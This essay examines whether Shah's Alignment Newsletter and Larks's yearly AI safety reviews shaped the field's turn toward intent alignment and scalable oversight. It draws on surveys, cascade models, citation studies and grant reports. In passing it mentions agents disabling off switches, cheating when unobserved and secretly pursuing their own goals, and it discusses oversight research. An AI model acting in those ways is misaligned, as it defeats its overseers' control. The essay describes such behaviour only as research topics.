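| People spending time on alignment problems | *Superintelligence*, 48 | 42 | Conversations and AI Safety Camp, 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Paid alignment researchers | Conversations, 28 | 19 or below | AI Safety Camp, 3.7 | 3.2 |

Newcomers used the newsletter a lot. Its total among them was second to that of the 80,000 Hours podcast, a series of long interviews from a careers charity, and slightly ahead of researchers' talks. But newcomers who had taken a course or joined a research camp usually rated that experience more useful. Paid researchers gave the newsletter their second-highest average rating, ahead of conversations at conferences, though at most six of them rated it.

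The recommendations differed in a similar way. For their peers, professionals favoured conversations (3.7) and AXRP (3.3), followed by Shah's newsletter and another on machine-learning safety (3.0 each). For newcomers, they preferred the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (3.7) and Robert Miles's videos (3.4), and Shah's newsletter was not on the published list. Newcomers mostly agreed with professionals about what newcomers should use.

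Shah replied that he wasn't sure what to conclude. The newsletter looked useful for the time it took, since some of the resources ranked above it took longer. But by dividing the totals by the averages, he calculated that 16 of the 51 people who spent time on alignment problems had read it, and at most six of the 30 paid researchers. This felt pretty low to him, and it counted against his main theory of how the newsletter did good, which was that people working on alignment used it to keep up.

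Shah probably underestimated his reach. The 51 and the 30 seem to be counts from all 139 people who described themselves, not from the 99 whose ratings remained. The same arithmetic would mean that only nine of the 30 paid researchers had spent half an hour talking to alignment researchers at conferences, which is hard to believe. If paid researchers' ratings were lost as often as everyone else's, about 21 of the 30 remained, and six readers would be nearer 30% than 20%, though still far from nearly everyone in the field. But by 2022 the turn towards intent alignment was several years old and Shah was publishing much less often, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers were reading him in 2018.

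Shah's *Value Learning* series and the series on iterated amplification were also on the list, but neither appears in any of the rankings that Filan published. MIRI's series on embedded agency appears in four, all from people working on alignment. Filan published only the top few entries in each ranking, so the first two series may have just missed the cutoff. Even so, the writing that researchers rated most useful was not mainly the writing that had argued for the turn toward intent alignment.

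Filan thought it was not ideal for someone whose own work was being rated to run the survey, and he worried about who had chosen to respond. Because people rated only what they had used, a high average from a few enthusiasts doesn't show that anyone else would benefit.

### Readers of the two reviews

Much less is known about who read Larks's charity comparison. It was on Filan's list but did not appear in any published ranking, and its total among all respondents was 85 or below, against 117 for the newsletter. Otherwise, the evidence is mostly votes and comments. LessWrong's *Literature Reviews* page gives these figures for the copies posted there, as they stood in 2025:

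| Edition | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 190 | 26 |
| 2019 | 130 | 18 |
| 2020 | 142 | 14 |
| 2021 | 168 | 28 |

These scores are good, but they are weak evidence that people used the reviews. GreaterWrong's archive for December 2018 places that year's edition between an essay on membership rules for voluntary groups (194 points) and one by Yudkowsky on transhumanism (186 points). The site estimates that Larks's review takes 62 minutes to read, while voting takes a second, so some voters may only have been thanking him for the effort. LessWrong also gives more weight to the votes of established users, so the points don't show how many people voted.

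People who answered Filan's survey said they got more out of the newsletter than the charity comparison, but the charity comparison would seem several times more valuable if judged by votes. Issue 84 of the newsletter, which carried the short version of Shah's review, has 23 points in the list of posts that link to *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, and issue 130 has eight. Most newsletter readers probably used email, where they couldn't vote.

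Issue 84 also went out by email, so more people may have seen Shah's review than the brief thread under it on the Forum suggests. Shah thanks Leike, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, so some people involved with the review already knew the field well and had little need of an introduction. The moderators curated the review, but that doesn't show how many people read it or what they learned.

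Some readers said what they had gained from Larks's reviews. One praised the 2018 edition on the EA Forum as an elegant summary of a complicated subject, and liked that it disclosed his connections and hid his conclusions. A commenter on *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* valued both the overview of research and the advice for donors. Another, who had been debating the problem Larks addressed, called the article "enormously helpful" but did not say what they decided.

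The surveys also didn't measure whether the publications affected readers' decisions. Filan asked whether people found a resource useful and would recommend it, but not whether it had changed their work. He later preferred to ask whether they had learned something from it, which is more specific but still doesn't cover what they did with it. His own survey had little visible effect. The only mention he found was from a reviewer at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had given it little attention when deciding whether to fund AXRP.

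Larks stopped writing the charity comparison after the 2021 edition and said he hoped it had been helpful. He stopped partly because he was busy and had many conflicts of interest, but he also thought that small donors, his intended readers, needed it less. In his view, if they gave to a large organisation that the big funders supported, their money would mostly replace money those funders would have given anyway. If the big funders had rejected the organisation, there was a high chance that the small donor was wrong about it. Larks doubted that he could help with small groups the funders had never heard of. One person replied that the review could now work by changing the minds of large funders who read it.

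## How can one tell whether a digest steers a field or records it?

In his retrospective on the newsletter's first year, Shah discussed only one way it might do serious harm. He thought nearly everyone in the field was reading it, so they might all come to believe something just because he had printed it. Each might then become overconfident on seeing that everyone else believed it too. This would be an information cascade, in which people follow others' stated views and stop adding evidence of their own.

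Shah wasn't too worried, because the newsletter covered so much that he seriously doubted a single idea could spread widely through it. Some readers would always forget it. He thought only "big" ideas that he repeated often could spread that way. The most obvious candidate was his general opposition to the traditional view of AI risk, which he associated with Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the traditional view still seemed quite common among researchers. Shah also said he would be really surprised if existing researchers had adopted a big idea solely because others believed it, though they might give other people's beliefs too much weight.

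This is decent evidence that the newsletter had not driven out the view its editor opposed, but the view may still have lost ground. If the share of researchers who held it had fallen from 70% to 50%, Shah could have called it common both times, and he had no count from before or after. He was also talking about existing researchers, while newcomers had fewer opinions of their own to set against his. And intent alignment fits his description of an idea that could spread this way, because it was a big idea and he kept returning to it.

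### How a cascade works

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show that sensible people can copy one another without any wish to conform. Suppose that researchers decide in turn whether to adopt a new approach, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right with probability *p*, somewhat above one half. Each can also see what earlier researchers decided, but not their hints.

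The first researcher follows her own hint. If the second has the same hint, he makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If both adopt the approach, the third should adopt it even if her own hint is unfavourable, because the first adoption cancels her hint and the second probably reflects another favourable one. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted it whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice and also adopts it regardless of his own hint. Everyone after him does the same, and their choices add no new evidence. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

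After two people, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/2, and the chance of no cascade is *p*(1 − *p*). The process restarts whenever there is no cascade, so the chance of eventually settling on the right answer is *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. For hints that are right 60% of the time, this is about 63%, so a queue of a thousand researchers does barely better than one researcher alone. If the researchers could see one another's hints, the evidence would keep accumulating and they would almost certainly get the answer right.

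Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on only a couple of decisions. One piece of public evidence, even one slightly weaker than a private hint, can be enough to make people use their own judgement again. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, where each hint is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81%. That chance rises to 98% if about ten public signals arrive over a thousand decisions.

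The version closest to a newsletter has a "fashion leader". If the best-informed person decides first, the second person copies that choice and so does everyone else. The people further back would be better off if the leader knew slightly less than they did, because the second person would then use his own hint and the people behind him would learn something from his choice.

The model leaves out reasons, though, and Shah gave six points in favour of Christiano's definition. Someone who read them, checked the essay and agreed was not part of a cascade, even if they would never have thought about the definition otherwise. The newsletter would have steered that reader by persuasion. A reader who skimmed the opinion and took the conclusion on trust would be closer to the model. People in the model also know who decided first, but someone on a forum who sees Christiano, Shah and three commenters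 agree may count five separate judgements when four of them come from the same essay.

### What deference can cost

Suppose 25 researchers each have to decide whether a line of research is a dead end, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their errors partly cancel and the majority is right about 85% of the time. Now suppose they all defer to an editor who is right 70% of the time. Each researcher is now right more often, but the group is right only 70% of the time.

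This can happen even if only some of them defer. If five follow the editor and the other 20 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 81% of the time. If ten follow the editor, that falls to 71%. Shah's argument that existing researchers would not adopt a paradigm just because others had is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since deference by a sizeable minority could cause most of the loss in accuracy.

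The example assumes a yes-or-no question with one right answer, equally able researchers and a result that depends on the majority. Above all, it assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all 25 had learned the subject from the same few essays and made exactly the same mistakes, the group would be right only 60% of the time, and the editor would be right more often. Alignment researchers in 2018 mostly read the same forum, and many worked in a handful of offices, so 85% is surely too high for them. A research field also doesn't have to act on a majority vote. A few people who keep working on the unpopular approach can limit the damage from a wrong consensus.

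### What a newspaper strike revealed

Influence is hard to measure because a good editor picks work that would have done well anyway. In 1991 David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues published a way around this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared articles from the journal's 1979 issues that the *New York Times* had reported on with articles in the same issue and category that it had not. According to UCSD (1991), the reported articles received 73% more scientific citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

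A strike helped test whether the reporters had simply chosen the best articles. It kept the newspaper off sale from August to November 1978, but the staff still produced a reduced edition for the record, choosing articles to cover that the public couldn't read about. Those articles received no more citations than the ones the newspaper passed over, as Dunwoody explained in *Research on Reporting*. Phillips and his colleagues also checked that a few very highly cited articles weren't producing the 1979 result. When they counted only citations in five leading journals, the gap grew to 92.7%, so even prominent specialists seem to have been affected.

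UCSD said the strike result disproved the idea that the newspaper merely picked papers that would have been widely cited anyway, but that claim is too strong. Twelve weeks of one journal can't supply many articles, and a small sample may show no difference even when there is one. *How open science helps researchers succeed* calls the study small and quasi-experimental, and treats the evidence that news coverage increases citations as tentative. The study is also hard to repeat. *How do the media report cancer research?* looked for a similar effect from BBC coverage, but without a strike it was difficult to tell how many citations the papers would have received without the coverage.

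The result applies only partly to the newsletter. The *New York Times* could alert doctors who had not opened the journal, and other news outlets followed its lead. Many of Shah's readers already visited the Alignment Forum, where they could have seen Christiano's essay. If the newsletter had a similar effect, it was probably larger for papers published elsewhere, and readers said it helped them most with those. Citations also measure attention, so a paper can collect many from people who think it is wrong.

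### Picking winners or making them

Without something like a strike, the same pattern can support opposite conclusions. In *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, Antonoyiannakis (2021) studied papers from a leading physics journal that eight platforms had highlighted. Highlights from the platforms that vetted papers most carefully were the best predictors of later citations. Antonoyiannakis concluded that highlighting identifies papers that will do well, which supports the "recording" view. But the more careful platforms may also have more readers, so publicity could explain part of the pattern.

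Evidence from machine learning suggests the opposite, but it has a similar weakness. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared more than 8,000 papers shared by social media influencers with papers that were similar in nine respects. The shared papers' median citation count was two to three times as high. Influencers may notice qualities that the nine measures miss, so their good taste probably explains some of this difference.

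Economists have better evidence. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research emailed more than 23,000 subscribers a list of new working papers, about 20 on average. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, so it was effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the paper at the top got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. Since the top papers were no better than the rest, the extra attention must have come from their position.

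This is the closest comparison to a weekly newsletter, and it shows that a digest can shift specialists' attention without making an argument. The papers Shah highlighted presumably benefited in the same way. But Feenberg and colleagues compared papers within one email, so their figures don't measure what a paper gains from being included in the email. That gain could be small. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) found that researchers invited to review a manuscript later cited its author 12 to 14% more often than a comparison group did. Such citations were rare, so the increase comes to roughly one extra citation a year for every 500 invitations.

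Early popularity may matter more than exposure. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 AI agents choose papers from the 114 regular research articles that an economics journal published in a year. Groups in which agents could see earlier choices covered 73 of the papers, while groups that chose independently covered 90. In a second experiment, giving randomly chosen papers five selections at the start raised the rate at which later agents picked them by about 46 percentage points. AI agents may follow the crowd more readily than researchers do, so the effect may not be as large in people.

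### What happens to papers after a review

The nearest evidence on the two yearly reviews comes from McMahan and McFarland's *Creative Destruction* (2021), which analysed 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016. Some of these articles were cited in the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to survey a field. The median article cited in one of these reviews could expect nearly 40% fewer citations afterwards, typically because later authors cited the review instead. About 30% of the articles gained citations.

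The papers that gained citations after a review tended to be those that linked separate groups of researchers. McMahan (2021), in *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?*, explained that a new field often begins as several tight clusters with only a few papers connecting them. After a review, everyone cites those connecting papers, and the original clusters loosen. McMahan added that another reviewer might have put different papers at the centre.

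Fields also change without reviews, so McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere. In this comparison, clusters loosened only about a third as much, which the researchers took to mean that at least some of the loosening would have happened anyway. But many of the matched articles were themselves reviews, so the comparison would understate the effect if ordinary reviews also reshape a field.

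Shah gave intent alignment this kind of connecting role in his 2018-19 review, where it linked the difficulty of learning human values to the methods for supervising powerful systems. If the pattern held, later authors would keep citing a few linking pieces such as Christiano's essay and forget most of the 300 other articles. But Shah was a doctoral student posting on a forum, without the authority of an invited expert in an established journal. An average over millions of articles is also a poor guide to a field of one or two hundred researchers, who can pass on ideas in conversation without citing anyone. An article can also lose citations without losing influence. Someone who learned about corrigibility from Shah's review might cite only the review and still spend years working on Christiano's idea.

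### Three tests

One test is timing, because a digest can't have caused a change that came before it. Christiano's definition predates the newsletter's first public issue, so the idea didn't come from the newsletter, though the newsletter might have helped spread it. The relevant date is when a researcher chose a project or a funder decided on a grant, which may be months before the paper or the payment appears. Even if the newsletter mentioned an idea before that date, this is weak evidence of influence. Shah searched for new work every week, so he would often have mentioned an idea before most researchers took it up, even if nobody was following his advice.

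Another test is whether the same people could have found the idea elsewhere. The best evidence for steering would come from researchers who could have met an idea only through the digest, or from two equally good ideas, one that Shah covered and one he missed by accident. His treatment of agent foundations comes close, since he left out work that he found hard to follow even though he considered it good. But difficult mathematics probably spreads slowly with or without a newsletter. Shah could also have influenced people who had already come across an idea, because someone might scroll past an essay on the Forum and read it only after he recommends it.

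The strike suggests a third test, which is whether anything changed when the digest stopped. Larks's last edition was for 2021, and the latest newsletter issue that Shah lists is from July 2022. If these publications steered the field, new ideas should have spread more slowly or less widely after that. Continued interest in intent alignment would fit either explanation, because a cascade can continue without the person who started it.

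The end of the newsletter and the end of the reviews are both weaker tests than the strike, which was sudden and had nothing to do with medical research. Shah had been publishing less often for some time, and Larks stopped partly because he thought his readers needed him less. Four months after the newsletter's July issue, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought so much attention to AI that a simple comparison of the years before and after would be nearly useless. Gaps while the newsletter was still running might be a better test, such as the summer of 2019, when it came out fortnightly, but a week's delay is a much smaller interruption than the strike.

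## Did researchers change course because of them?

OpenAI and DeepMind were training AI systems on human judgements before the newsletter existed. In June 2017, their researchers published a joint paper on learning from human preferences, an early example of reward modelling in which people compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour. Shah's first public issue came out ten months later, and Larks published only once a year.

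### The order of events

| Date | Work | What the digests did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Christiano separates "control" from teaching AI human values | No newsletter yet |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind's paper on human preferences | No newsletter yet |
| 7 April 2018 | Christiano's definition of alignment | Shah covered it in April and on 19 November; Larks did not review it that year |
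| May 2018 | Debate paper from OpenAI | Shah had discussed it by November; Larks reviewed it in December |
| Autumn 2018 | Alignment Forum series on amplification and value learning | Shah covered the posts as they appeared; Larks mentioned the value learning series in December |
| November 2018 | DeepMind's reward modelling agenda | Shah highlighted it the same month; Larks reviewed it in December |

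Christiano published his definition two days before the newsletter's first public issue, and the debate paper followed within a month. Its three authors could hardly have planned, tested and written it in response to a newsletter a few weeks old.

DeepMind's agenda came late enough that the newsletter's influence is a little harder to rule out. But Shah argued at length for Christiano's definition in issue 33 and highlighted the agenda in issue 34, and a week is too short for six people to write a research agenda. His brief summary in April had not argued for the definition.

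The agenda points to other causes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) started from a practical problem in machine learning. A system that learns from rewards can use the score in a game, but ordering food, answering emails and running a business don't come with a score. The researchers wanted to get the missing score from the user, and asked how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They credited earlier lists of safety problems by several groups, including one that Christiano published in 2017.

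Leike and colleagues did not mean quite the same thing by "intentions" as Christiano did. They asked for behaviour that matches what the user intends, and Christiano's well-meaning assistant would fail that test if it bought the wrong fruit. They also divided the work into learning what to achieve, by training a reward model on feedback, and learning how to achieve it. This is close to the older split between defining good behaviour and optimising for it, which Shah was urging researchers to abandon. If they had taken their framing from the newsletter, they probably would not have kept this division.

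"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" had a much narrower aim than aligning AI with all human values. It considered one agent serving one user and left aside whose preferences should count, how to combine them and when an agent should disobey, though it acknowledged that these questions were obviously important. It assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage this with one another, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

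They also hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with a class of failures, such as an agent disabling its off switch or cheating when nobody is watching. They supported this with a short existence proof. If the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably isn't empty, then some reward function leads to acceptable behaviour, namely one that rewards the agent only while its history stays in that set. The proof is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find the function. Shah used much the same mathematics for his twitching robot.

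### How the methods travelled

Three of the DeepMind authors, Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had written the 2017 preferences paper with Christiano and others, so they did not need a newsletter to learn what he was working on.

Later job moves show the same thing more clearly. Recursive reward modelling came from DeepMind, and debate came from OpenAI. Thomas and Eli's 2022 overview of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed recursive reward modelling as part of OpenAI's approach and debate as part of DeepMind's. By then Leike had moved to OpenAI and Irving to DeepMind, so each method had changed laboratories along with one of its inventors.

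Only three of the 24 rows in their table list scalable oversight as a focus, but two of those are for large employers. They put OpenAI's alignment staff at 30 and DeepMind's at 20 to 25, though DeepMind was also working on several other problems. The third was Ought, with 10 employees. CHAI, with about 20 people, was still partly pursuing Stuart Russell's programme of AI systems that are uncertain about what people want. These figures are best guesses by two people who spent about 75 hours on the project. If they are roughly right, a few hiring decisions could have changed the balance of the field more than anything newsletter readers decided for themselves.

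Some of the people those laboratories hired may have chosen to work on oversight after reading Shah. Staff numbers can't rule this out, and recruits are more likely than Leike or Irving to have relied on a digest.

The idea also spread through the Alignment Forum. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, cited in *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half the respondents called the Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The daily series published at its launch put Christiano's arguments directly in front of many specialists. But Shah edited the value learning series, so his influence overlaps with the Forum's even where the newsletter played no part.

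Shah also made his case in talks and interviews. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019 while he was a doctoral student, he questioned the idea that AI would be a general intelligence into which someone plugs a goal. Trained networks seemed to him more like collections of rules of thumb that happen to earn high rewards. He expected this to make AI easier to correct, though he warned that his reasons were getting "more and more sketchy" as he went down his list.

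Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improved, because they would learn many of the concepts that people use. He told AI Impacts that people in the field had hardly debated this idea, and that nobody had really brought it to their attention. By then he had been sending out a weekly newsletter for 16 months. He hadn't yet fully worked out the argument and hoped to do so within a year, which may be why he had not pushed it. Still, having a newsletter had evidently not been enough to get his idea discussed.

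### What researchers have said

No researcher is known to have said publicly that an issue of the newsletter, Shah's review or a charity comparison changed what they worked on. People rarely write such things down, and a small influence on a decision is easy to forget. But alignment researchers are unusually willing to explain in public how they changed their minds, so the lack of any known example is some evidence that few changed course because of these publications.

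Weaker evidence comes from two LessWrong users who nominated *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* as one of the best posts of 2018, though neither mentioned changing projects. One nominated it primarily because of Shah's comment underneath it, which they had found "very illuminating". Shah had strongly encouraged newsletter readers to look at that comment, so the newsletter may have sent this person there, but they could also have found it on the Forum. The other nominator wrote that the essay had crystallised their view of the core problem, though they thought they had already had similar intuitions. This nominator had explained the point in a comment on the essay, so they may have been Shah himself.

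The most informative case is Neel Nanda's *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, from the end of 2021. Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment research and had found the field confusing. Among the overviews he particularly liked, he named Shah's literature review, an interview with Shah, and a breakdown of the field by Christiano. He was new, was looking for direction and thought highly of Shah's review, so he is the kind of reader it might have steered.

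By then Nanda had started working on interpretability at Anthropic, and he was most excited about that and inner alignment. He valued Shah's review but then went to work on a subject it barely covered. One person's career can't settle the question, but it shows that a researcher can find a review useful without choosing the work its author would have recommended.

Nanda's overview also shows how newcomers were learning about the field by then. It began as his final project on the AGI Safety Fellowship, a course organised by Richard Ngo, and he got feedback from more than 30 people. Ngo had written summaries for the newsletter in 2018, so he may have passed on some of what he learned there to his students. A course is more likely than an email to change someone's plans, because students spend weeks on the material and have to defend their views.

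### Counting the literature

If many researchers moved from value learning to oversight between 2018 and 2020, their papers should show it. Two groups collected enough papers to check.

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* presented about 930 items on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They sorted them only into technical safety, which covers the design of AI systems, and "meta" safety, which covers areas such as forecasting and governance. Value learning and amplification are both technical, so a researcher could have switched from one to the other without changing the totals. Riedel and Deibel hoped to add finer categories.

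Riedel and Deibel did find one change that they couldn't explain. Organisations with a safety focus produced 73 formal technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. Including other organisations made the fall smaller, from 92 to 82, and including blog posts turned it into a rise, from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel suggested that the pandemic might have caused the fall, or that they might have missed recent papers because they had found many items through existing reviews, which can't list later work. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

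Their main analysis also left out blog posts, because they had collected the posts too haphazardly. That is a serious gap for this question, since Christiano's definition, Shah's reply and most of the dispute with Dai appeared as posts and comments.

Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) used software to sort a large collection of alignment texts into clusters, instead of choosing the subjects in advance. It found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields developing in parallel. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists the five clusters as agent alignment, foundational work, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

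Oversight has no cluster of its own. *Ten Hard Problems* placed it under tool alignment, together with interpretability and work on language models. Tool alignment concerns systems that classify, predict or generate text. The paper put research on human preferences under value alignment, and reward learning and Russell's programme under agent alignment, which concerns systems that learn to act. If tool alignment had grown quickly after 2018, interpretability could have been the reason as easily as oversight. In any case, Kirchner and colleagues gave no yearly shares for the clusters. They noticed a recent fall in papers on a major preprint server, but dismissed it as spurious in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of their study.

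Both collections depend partly on the digests. Riedel and Deibel listed Larks's reviews and Shah's spreadsheet among their sources, and Kirchner and colleagues also drew on both publications. Work that Shah and Larks overlooked was therefore somewhat more likely to be missing from these collections too.

Larks's tags are the closest thing to a yearly count by topic, and he had more entries on both amplification and value learning in 2020 than in 2019. So none of these sources shows researchers leaving value learning for oversight in those years. The shift toward oversight is much easier to see in what a few prominent people argued than in what the field published. Perhaps many researchers never changed course, and new money and staff went into oversight while the older work continued.

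### After the digests stopped

There is no sign that Shah has revived the newsletter or that Larks has revived the charity comparison. If Shah had been keeping Christiano's definition in use, people should have referred to it less after he stopped publishing the newsletter in 2022.

One rough way to check is to count the posts that link to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. By the end of 2021, 27 posts on LessWrong and its sister sites had done so, and 14 of those were issues of the newsletter. Shah recommended the essay in issue 33 and kept linking to it in the newsletter until April 2021. Two other posts linked to it later that year, but none did in 2022 or 2023, although a few people mentioned it in comments.

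| Period | Newsletter issues linking to the essay | Other posts linking to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to December 2021 | 14 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 to September 2026 | 0 | 12 |

The drop from 13 other posts in about three years to none in the next two is probably too large to be chance. Other writers stopped linking to the essay at about the time Shah did, which is some of the better evidence that his attention mattered. But writers also stop linking to a definition once everyone knows it, and Shah wound down the newsletter just as large language models were giving the field new things to discuss. When the links returned in 2024, there was no newsletter to encourage them. One of the new posts, "Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI", descends from the 2018 argument. Posts were still citing the essay in September 2026.

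Research on oversight didn't slow down either. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. This fits the view that the laboratories had their own reasons for the work, but it would also fit a cascade that continued without the person who had helped to start it.

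### Later maps of the field

Other people took over the summarising. The nearest thing to a successor is an annual review that began in 2023, whose third edition Arb Research (2025) published as *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They called it shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. The details should be treated with some care, as one reader complained in a comment that the entry on their own group had working links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model.

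If Shah's review had shaped how researchers pictured the field, later maps should resemble the review. The table compares where the two subjects appear in each one.

| Map | Learning what people value | Overseeing capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's review (January 2020) | A section near the start | Later sections, after intent alignment |
| Kirchner and colleagues (2022) | A cluster called value alignment | No cluster of its own |
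| Thomas and Eli (2022) | Mostly under CHAI and a related academic group | Under OpenAI, Ought and DeepMind |
| Arb Research (2025) | Several entries, including one on AI assistants that learn preferences | Entries on debate and on weaker models supervising stronger ones |

A long academic survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), covers both subjects together. Its chapter on learning from feedback includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the formal version of Russell's programme, and ends with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Shah's progression from value learning through intent alignment to oversight did not become the standard way to explain the field. The annual review comes closest, because it separates methods that control an AI from methods that use AI to help with alignment, but its compilers were sorting current work and did not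 argue that one part led to the next.

The older programme also remains part of the field. A CHAI researcher's *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) begins with value learning and specification. The website of the annual review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, links 24 research agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six to the difficulty of making AI corrigible. But the 24 include work other than value learning, such as removing harmful text from training data and adjusting a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

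They also include writing down, in ordinary language, the values and rules a model should follow, and then training the model on them. This revives, in a small way, the idea of specifying human values in advance, but the model has to interpret the text, so nobody needs a complete formula that scores every possible outcome.

### What happened to intent and oversight

The word "intent" reached a far larger public through language models. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on training such models to follow instructions, with Christiano and Leike among its authors. It described alignment as getting a model to follow its user's intent. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and a reward model learned from the rankings, much as in the 2017 work.

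This method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better, so it doesn't solve the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. It also attracts far more work than scalable oversight does. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff were improving models by adjusting their outputs in broadly this way. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the number working on weak-to-strong supervision at between two and 20. OpenAI had closed Superalignment in 2024, and Arb Research found no named successor and no public alignment agenda at the company. The success of instruction-following models was not a victory for the whole programme of 2018, because they were the part that was commercially useful from the start.

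By 2025, Shah was also in a position to shape DeepMind's work on oversight from inside the company, though he can't have started it, because DeepMind's 2018 agenda predates his arrival. Arb Research listed him first among DeepMind's safety staff and named him among people who monitor models' written reasoning and test whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. In the same year, he co-wrote Google DeepMind's published approach to the safety of highly capable AI. It relies partly on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge an AI's work, and it treats misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.

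The word "knowingly" keeps the distinction between bad motives and honest mistakes that Shah had defended in 2018. A company's stated approach influences its researchers much more directly than a recommendation in an email does, because they have to take some notice of it. The newsletter probably helped Shah become well known and may have contributed to his career. But anything he achieved at DeepMind he achieved as a researcher there, and it is little evidence of whether his subscribers changed their plans.

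Meanwhile, researchers kept using "value alignment" for work that often has little to do with values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They had planned to classify each paper's theory of human values, but so few papers defined human values that they added a question about whether each paper defined them. Most relied on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better. Many papers used a language model in place of the person, so Smart and colleagues also added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any humans.

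Smart and colleagues' method makes this result somewhat more likely. They started from four influential papers, including the 2017 preferences paper and OpenAI's instruction-following paper, and collected work that cited them. All four are about learning from people's judgements of AI behaviour, so research that treats values in another way was less likely to be included. The starting points are still informative, because these critics were looking for the works that had defined technical alignment, and they chose papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic but no Alignment Forum essays.

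They also complained that researchers seldom ask whose values an AI should follow. Leike and colleagues had set that question aside in 2018 to concentrate on one agent and one user. Dai had worried that same year that a narrow definition of alignment would lead people to neglect the problems outside it. The complaint suggests he was at least partly right, but companies selling a product to individual users would have had reason to postpone the question regardless of which definition Shah recommended.

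Some of the newest alignment research no longer depends on a digest written by a person. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses four AI "librarian" agents to write a survey of earlier methods. Five AI researchers, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours reading it, searching the web, and choosing and testing a method. Such a system would allow an experiment that nobody could run on Shah's subscribers. One could give some of the AI researchers a survey that praises oversight, give others a neutral survey or none, and count how many in each group change their plans.

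## Did funders move money because of them?

Between 2019 and 2021, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund published long explanations of their grants, and one manager credited Shah's summaries by name.

### A grant that names the newsletter

The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) covers $394,200 in grants to 12 recipients. One of the two largest was $75,000 for CHAI. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for it, wrote that CHAI had hosted several people who did very good work on alignment, "most prominently Rohin Shah", and pointed to the newsletter and the 2018-19 review. He thought Shah accounted for a large fraction of CHAI's impact, mostly through distillation (explaining existing ideas clearly) and helping the field grow, more than through new research. He considered both kinds of work neglected.

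The digests helped CHAI get money, but the money could not pay for more of them, because Shah was about to leave and CHAI wanted to hire a research engineer to help its students run machine-learning experiments. Habryka saw nobody else at CHAI doing what Shah did, so he was unsure about CHAI's future, but he hoped that a place that had helped Shah would help others like Shah. He gave himself a roughly 20% chance of changing his mind about such grants. He added that the other managers who backed this one had fewer doubts, so they might well have approved it without his admiration for Shah.

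Habryka did not share Shah's view of which research mattered most, either. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), he ranked the series on embedded agency the most important writing on alignment of the previous 12 months, and the paper on mesa optimisation probably second. He did not mention Shah's *Value Learning* series, which came out in the same period. He most wanted to fund conceptual clarification of the kind MIRI did.

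Habryka also had closer ties to the digests than most readers did. He worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with Ben Pace, who had suggested the 2018-19 review to Shah and who helped Habryka write up his grants in 2019. Habryka would have known about Shah's work even without reading the newsletter.

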